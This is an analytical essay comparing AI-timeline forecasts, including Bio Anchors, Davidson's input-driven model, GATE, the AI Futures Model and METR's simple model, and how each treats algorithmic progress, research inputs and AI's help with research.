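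The second change rests mostly on judgement. Crox guesses that companies could have used the AI systems of late 2024 to automate 2.5% of AI research and development tasks, and considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. He estimates that those systems had an effective training compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP, partly by inferring the size of two of them from their developers' prices. He then keeps Davidson's guess that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective training compute. Starting from 2.5%, a little over five remain, so the requirement for full automation falls from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³².

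Together the two changes bring the date forward by about eleven years. This is less than the sum of their separate effects, because a lower requirement saves less time when effective compute is growing fast. Growing by an order of magnitude takes two and a half years at 2.5× a year, but only about eleven months at 12×.

Crox's date of around 2030 is the average of three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, in 2027–28 and in 2035. He mostly set Davidson's feedback loops aside and entered growth rates by hand, because AI contributes little to research in the model until about a year before full automation. He estimates that the feedback brings full automation forward by one or two years in the central scenario, and that it would still arrive by about 2030 without the feedback. The updated forecast therefore depends far more on its growth rates and its requirement than on how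 it treats research.

The central scenario has held up fairly well so far. In it, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research and development by the end of 2026, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's own in August. But the scenario also put the figure at 10% by the end of 2025, and Anthropic's measure was still around 1% in March 2026. The two measures aren't the same, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

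### The case for one wrong rate

Alexander thinks most of Cotra's model has held up. Progress has come from more computing, effective compute has been a useful measure, and her projections of spending and hardware prices were good. He thinks the big exception was her estimate of algorithmic progress, and that correcting that one number would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. Anson Ho agrees in his primer for Epoch AI that the error may have made her median more than a decade too late.

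The low rate came mainly from Cotra's source. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time implies growth of 1.7× a year, which Cotra adjusted down to about 1.3×. On a log scale, that adjustment accounts for less than a third of the gap between 1.3× and 3×. Alexander's explanation for the rest is that AlexNet's accuracy had become easy to reach and left few easy gains, while the hardest tasks of the day still had a lot of room for improvement.

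Correcting the halving time would not have been enough, however, because Cotra also capped how much algorithms could improve. If efficiency had tripled every year, her medium-horizon curve would have reached its cap of three orders of magnitude around 2026. After that, only hardware and spending could have brought the date closer, and no faster than before. A forecaster who uses the measured rate also has to raise the caps.

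Without ceilings, Alexander's argument works well, though on Crox's figures the error in physical computing is almost as large as the one in software. Suppose again that effective compute has to grow by nine orders of magnitude. At 2.5× a year, that takes 23 years. Correcting software alone cuts the time to about 12 years, correcting physical computing alone cuts it to 13, and correcting both cuts it to 8.

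Alexander also writes that Crox gets a date of 2030 by putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model. Those numbers alone only move the date to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from the lower requirement, which is based on Crox's guess about automation.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, blames the miss on Cotra's estimate of how much computing such a system needs. It argues that this estimate is the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks the estimate matters little, because Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

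Crox's figures suggest that the requirement matters more than Alexander allows, since lowering it moved the date by eight years. But much of that effect comes from the slow growth in the original model, where each extra order of magnitude adds years. This part of the forecast is the hardest to score because nobody will know the true requirement until somebody has built such a system.

### Did research inputs grow faster than assumed?

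Under the input-driven model, 1.3× a year may instead have been a reasonable rate for the research effort of the 2010s, and efficiency may have sped up because companies then put far more into research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a related objection to Cotra's report. He argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people working hard on the problem would probably find better ones first. Alexander replies that no such new approach has appeared, and that the existing one produced results sooner. Extra effort could still have improved the existing methods faster.

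An illustrative calculation supports this explanation. Davidson had research inputs growing by 20% a year, which with an r of 1.25 gives efficiency growth of 1.26×. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year. With the same r, the equation then gives:

- 2^1.25 ≈ 2.4× a year if inputs double
- 3^1.25 ≈ 3.9× a year if they triple

The measured 3× falls between the two, so Davidson's equation and his r would have produced about the right rate if he had expected the hiring boom. They would not produce the 10× a year that Ho now considers most likely for all of training, because that would require inputs to grow 6.3× a year.

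But the agreement is weaker than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a company's headcount is not the same as its number of researchers. Headcount growth can also overstate growth in the whole field's research effort, because a laboratory can triple its staff by hiring people who were already doing AI research elsewhere. Suppose the leading laboratories employ a tenth of the field and triple in a year, while the rest grows by 20%. Total effort then rises by only 38%, and the equation gives efficiency growth of 1.5× a year. The right growth rate for research effort is probably between that of the whole field and that of the leading laboratories, because researchers at those laboratories have far more computing for experiments than most others.

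The value of r is also doubtful, because Davidson based it on growth of only 20% a year in computer vision research. Erdil and colleagues' count of people publishing in the field grew by about 88% a year. If Davidson had used that figure, his r would have been about 0.4, and inputs growing two- to threefold a year would give algorithmic progress of only 1.3× to 1.6× a year. Keeping r at 1.25 makes sense only if research grew slowly in the 2010s and sped up afterwards.

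The 3× estimate is an average for 2012 to 2023, and most of that period came before the hiring boom. If language models were already improving at that pace before 2020, Cotra's rate was too low from the start, and a later surge in research isn't needed to explain the miss.

Efficiency would also have taken time to respond. Suppose λ is 1 and input growth jumps from 20% a year to Crox's 2.4×. Three years later, efficiency is growing at about 2.4× a year but has risen only fivefold since the jump, compared with 27-fold at a steady 3×. A boom that began in 2022 can therefore explain fast progress in 2025 much better than it can explain a high average up to 2023.

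The growing size of training runs may also explain part of the error. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of Gundlach and colleagues' work, attributes 91% of the efficiency gains they could explain to changes that help more at larger scale. If so, fast growth in physical computing helped software efficiency grow quickly, and the two errors in the comparisons above are partly the same error. Scale can't explain all of the progress, though. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before his February 2026 primer without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the likelier reason.

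### The same slow rate in both models

We can't tell from the miss which form is right, because Davidson's input-driven model started with almost exactly the same software growth as Cotra's fixed trend. Raising the growth factor from 1.3 to 3 corrects Cotra's trend, at least if the ceilings are also removed, and raising input growth from 20% to 140% corrects Davidson's model equally well.

An input-driven form could have used Cotra's own spending forecast to predict faster algorithmic progress. Her report projected a huge rise in spending on training by 2025, and she was roughly right. Even if research budgets had only doubled each year alongside that spending, an r of 1.25 would have implied efficiency growth of almost 2.4× a year, far closer to the measured rate than her 1.3×.

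Davidson's equation could make this connection, but he entered slow growth in research spending when companies were already expanding fast. Yearly figures for both research input and efficiency, from before and after the boom, would make it easier to judge whether the connection is real.

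## Which form do current forecasts use, and does the added detail help?

The most detailed forecasts in use today are input-driven. GATE, the AI Futures Model and a smaller model from METR all calculate software progress from research effort, as Davidson's did. Epoch AI's Direct Approach and the projections in *From AGI to ASI* use fixed trends. The dates from all these forecasts are hard to compare because they are for different milestones, and some of the forecasts don't give an arrival date.

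### Two projections with fixed trends

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, replaces Cotra's comparison to the human brain with an estimate, based on scaling laws, of how much computing a language model would need before a reader could no longer tell long passages of its output from human writing. It then compares this requirement with projections of spending, chips and algorithms. Users can change the rate of algorithmic progress, but in the model that rate does not depend on research effort.

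*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, multiplies three growth rates from the past decade. Computing per dollar has grown about 1.5× a year, investment in computing 2.5× and algorithmic efficiency 3×. The product is about 11×, which the researchers round down to 10×. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. They separately discuss the possibility that AI systems could improve AI research and push growth above this trend.

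The ten-year total depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The same report cites an estimate of 6× a year, which would make the total about a thousand times larger than a rate of 3× would.

The researchers also consider what happens if investment stops growing as fast as it has. They expect better chips and algorithms to keep making a fixed AI workload at least 4× cheaper each year, or a million times cheaper in ten years. This assumes that algorithms improve as fast as before, even though companies would have less new computing for experiments. If instead experiment compute is the only research input, it now grows only 1.5× a year, and λ and β are both 1, the workload becomes about 9,000 times cheaper in ten years. The two forms then differ by a factor of about a hundred.

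### In GATE, investment follows expected returns

*GATE* calculates how fast research spending grows, which Davidson had to choose. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips and chip factories, hardware and software research, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner chooses the split that gives the highest total value of consumption over time, with later consumption counted for less. As in Davidson's model, more effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which enlarges the economy and leaves more to invest.

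Research spending therefore depends on what AI is likely to be worth. Suppose full automation is a few years away and would be worth $10 trillion, and that $100 billion of extra research would bring it forward by a year. At a discount rate of 5%, getting it a year sooner is worth nearly $500 billion, so the planner pays for the research. If the research has only a 10% chance of working, it is worth less than $50 billion, so the planner doesn't pay for it.

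Software progress in GATE can speed up before AI does any research, simply because automation looks close and valuable. A fixed trend cannot represent this speed-up. Davidson's "wake-up" has a similar effect, but he set its timing and size himself.

The planner is also the least realistic part of GATE. By default, it knows exactly how much computing each stage of automation requires, and it acts for the whole of society. Real investors know much less, and they capture only part of the value their research creates. One optional setting makes investors unsure how much computing automation requires and has them revise their beliefs as they see results. Another makes the planner ignore part of the benefit of research, so it invests too little. The model also makes it costly to expand production quickly, which limits sudden jumps in investment.

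GATE replaces a guess about spending growth with guesses about what causes it, because users still have to choose how uncertain investors are and how much of the benefit they ignore. This helps forecasters who want to know how spending would respond to a policy or a disappointing product, but it doesn't necessarily give a better date. With GATE's median parameters, AI that can do almost everything arrives in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which announced another model, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

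### Coding and research judgement in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its AI Futures Model, from December 2025, divides research into two skills. Coding turns ideas into experiments. "Research taste" is the judgement researchers use to choose experiments and learn from the results. The equation is

dA/dt = T · X · A^(1−β)

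where T is research taste and X is experiment throughput, a measure of how much experimental work the company gets done. AI affects the two in different ways:

1. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve until it reaches 100%.
2. Coding labour increases. With a σ of about a third between coding tasks, automating half of them can raise it at most 2.8-fold.
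3. Extra coders get in each other's way, so the model takes roughly the square root of coding labour, which turns 2.8 into 1.7.
4. The model combines coding labour with experiment compute to get X. The two are mild complements, so coding alone cannot raise X without limit.
5. The model multiplies X by the average taste of the company's researchers. AI taste improves with effective compute, and AI systems replace the researchers whose judgement they surpass.

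The December version assumed that the best researcher in a thousand gets about 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median one, an ability the modellers call research taste. If AI raised the company's average from the median to that level, software would at first improve 3.7 times as fast with the same coders and chips. Better taste makes every experiment more useful, so a shortage of computing doesn't cancel the gain. The modellers therefore expect taste to drive most of any self-sustaining acceleration. With Lifland's median parameters, improvements in taste alone would not be enough to sustain it, since each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before, but the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

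There is little evidence for these numbers. The modellers based their estimate of how fast AI taste improves on how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. Their 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2 to about 200 times.

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In December, the model gave a median arrival date of late 2030 with Eli Lifland's parameters. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts Lifland's forecast at mid-2030 and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's at mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed.

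The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. A commenter noted that Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was by then less than two and a half years away. The group also said that its dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a slowdown by governments or companies would mean later dates.

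### How much does AI's help with research change the date?

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes this easier to work out. Thomas Kwa built the model in about 15 hours. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not treat taste separately. In the notation used here, its equation is

dA/dt = (L/(1−x))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

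where L is the number of human researchers, x the share of research tasks that AI does, and C physical computing. As effective compute grows, x rises along an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing contribute.

Kwa ran the model many times, drawing parameters from ranges that were mostly educated guesses. In the median run, AI does 99% of AI research and development by 2032. A rough calculation using the midpoint of each range shows how the form of the model affects the forecast. The calculation starts in January 2026, with software efficiency growing 5× a year and AI doing 37.5% of the research. For AI's share to reach 99%, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold.

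| Software progress | Growth of A by 2029 | Growth of A by 2033 | Effective compute for 99% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend of 5× a year | 125× | 78,000× | Start of 2032 |
| Input-driven, AI does more and more of the research | 83× | 6,900× | Early 2033 |
| Input-driven, AI's share stays at 37.5% | 59× | 2,500× | Late 2033 |

The forecast date depends mostly on growth in computing, and switching off further automation delays it by only about nine months. Automation gives each remaining human task 62 times as much labour by the end, but because α is about 0.2, this raises research effort only 2.4-fold.

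The fixed trend gives the earliest date because METR assumes that inputs will soon grow more slowly. It assumes that the number of researchers doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Computing power grows 2.6× a year until 2029, then 2× a year, and the rate gradually falls after that. In this example, AI's help doesn't fully make up for the slowdown.

All three dates fall within two years of each other, although the growth of A differs 30-fold by 2033. The dates depend more on a guess unrelated to the model's form, which is how much effective compute has to grow for AI to get from 50% of the tasks to 73%. Kwa was unsure of this factor and put it between about 4 and 67. Across that range, even the fixed-trend date moves from the start of 2029 to the start of 2035.

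AI's help mattered much more in the model behind *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one version, removing research speed-ups made Lifland's median for a superhuman coder four years later, according to titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The group later decided that the model had overstated the effect. The model had implicitly set β to 0, so the gains from AI's help never faded.

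With Lifland's median parameters, the December 2025 model put the superhuman coder in December 2031 instead of January 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides this shift of nearly five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Experiment compute limits research | 1 year |
| Computing and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
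| Other parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

The group says that these improvements in modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. This is worrying, because bad modelling of the research process alone can put an input-driven forecast several years out. The old model would probably have been more accurate if it had left out AI's help with research than if it had included a feedback loop that ignored diminishing returns.

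### titotal's objection to complexity

titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the code of the April 2025 model and concluded that its extra parts made it less trustworthy. The central target was a curve for time horizons. In this curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

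4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever it is at the start. An AI that could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes.

METR had published only 11 data points, too few to confirm or rule out such a curve. titotal fitted them with two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, and the fits were almost equally good. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a time horizon of a few months. The model had at least nine parameters, many of them guesses, so it could have matched the past while predicting almost anything.

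It also matched the past badly. When run backwards, its formula for AI speed-ups implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. The AI Futures Project later found a bug in this part of the code.

The modellers paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Their new model corrects several faults, including the omission of diminishing returns. It keeps the accelerating curve for time horizons but changes its rate. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder would move from 2029 to 2034 if time horizons grew at a steady rate in effective compute. METR found that changing the acceleration parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

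This part of titotal's criticism is still convincing, but it is not an argument against calculating software progress from research inputs. The curve describes how benchmark results improve as effective compute grows. A forecaster who assumed a fixed trend in software progress would need the same curve to predict a date from time horizons, and would face the same problem.

In the critique, titotal agrees with METR's decision to fit nothing more complicated than steady exponential growth to so few points, but doesn't claim that a plain trend is right. titotal declines to give a forecast and recommends plans that would work under very different timelines. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader's response, accepts much of the critique but defends using such models in practice.

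### What a plain trend assumes

The modellers reply that extending a trend line also requires assumptions. METR's simple projection of time horizons assumes that computing and staff will keep growing as they have, that AI will not speed up research any more than it already does, and that every doubling is equally hard. Someone who extends the line may never consider these assumptions, whereas in a model with separate parameters, readers can see them and enter their own values.

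titotal's own examples support this. Two of the six curves in the critique are plain exponentials that differ only in which years they use. Extending the whole METR record reaches Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder in 2035, while extending only the fast growth of 2024–2025 reaches it in mid-2029. The choice of years moves the date by about six years, and nothing in the equation for a straight line says which to use.

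Even so, writing a guess down doesn't make it more reliable, and a detailed model is easy to overrate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* now uses three ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs: time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But they use the same equations for research and the same projections of computing and staff, so they would share any error in those. The forecasters also chose the parameters themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

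The same update includes a three-parameter model, which the group calls the best simple model for this milestone. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The full model gives similar results. If uplift is currently 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, the wait is 3.7 years. For this milestone, a good measurement of current uplift would help more than adding another equation to the model.

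### Horizon and changing inputs

Over about two years, titotal's argument is stronger, because companies have already ordered many of the chips they will use and the gap between the two forms is small. In the calculation with METR's midpoints, the fixed trend and the full input-driven model differ by a factor of 1.5 after three years. Errors in the starting rate or in the definition of the milestone could easily be larger. A plain trend is also easier to check, since a forecaster can see within months whether it is failing.

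The modellers' argument is stronger for longer forecasts. By 2033, the same two projections of A differ 11-fold, mostly because METR expects growth in staff and computing to slow around 2029. A forecaster who agrees needs an equation to work out how much that slowdown would slow software progress. One who expects investment to respond to AI's profits also needs something like GATE's planner, even if simpler. The accuracy of either forecast depends on whether those expectations are right.

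Research automation is harder to model. It is changing now, so a plain trend is likely to miss something, but past data are little help in modeling the change. METR considers a test against earlier years infeasible because AI did very little of the research before 2025. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also corrects for AI's existing contribution to progress, since the group had treated the current pace as if humans alone were responsible for it. Without the correction, the forecast dates would have been too early.

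Extra detail is therefore easier to justify in some parts of a model than in others. Forecasters have some evidence about how staff and computing will grow, from developers' spending plans and the supply of chips. Nobody has comparable evidence about how quickly AI will acquire research taste, or how much that taste will matter once coding takes little effort. Until someone measures these, a model with separate equations for coding and taste is mainly useful for finding out which guesses change the forecast date.
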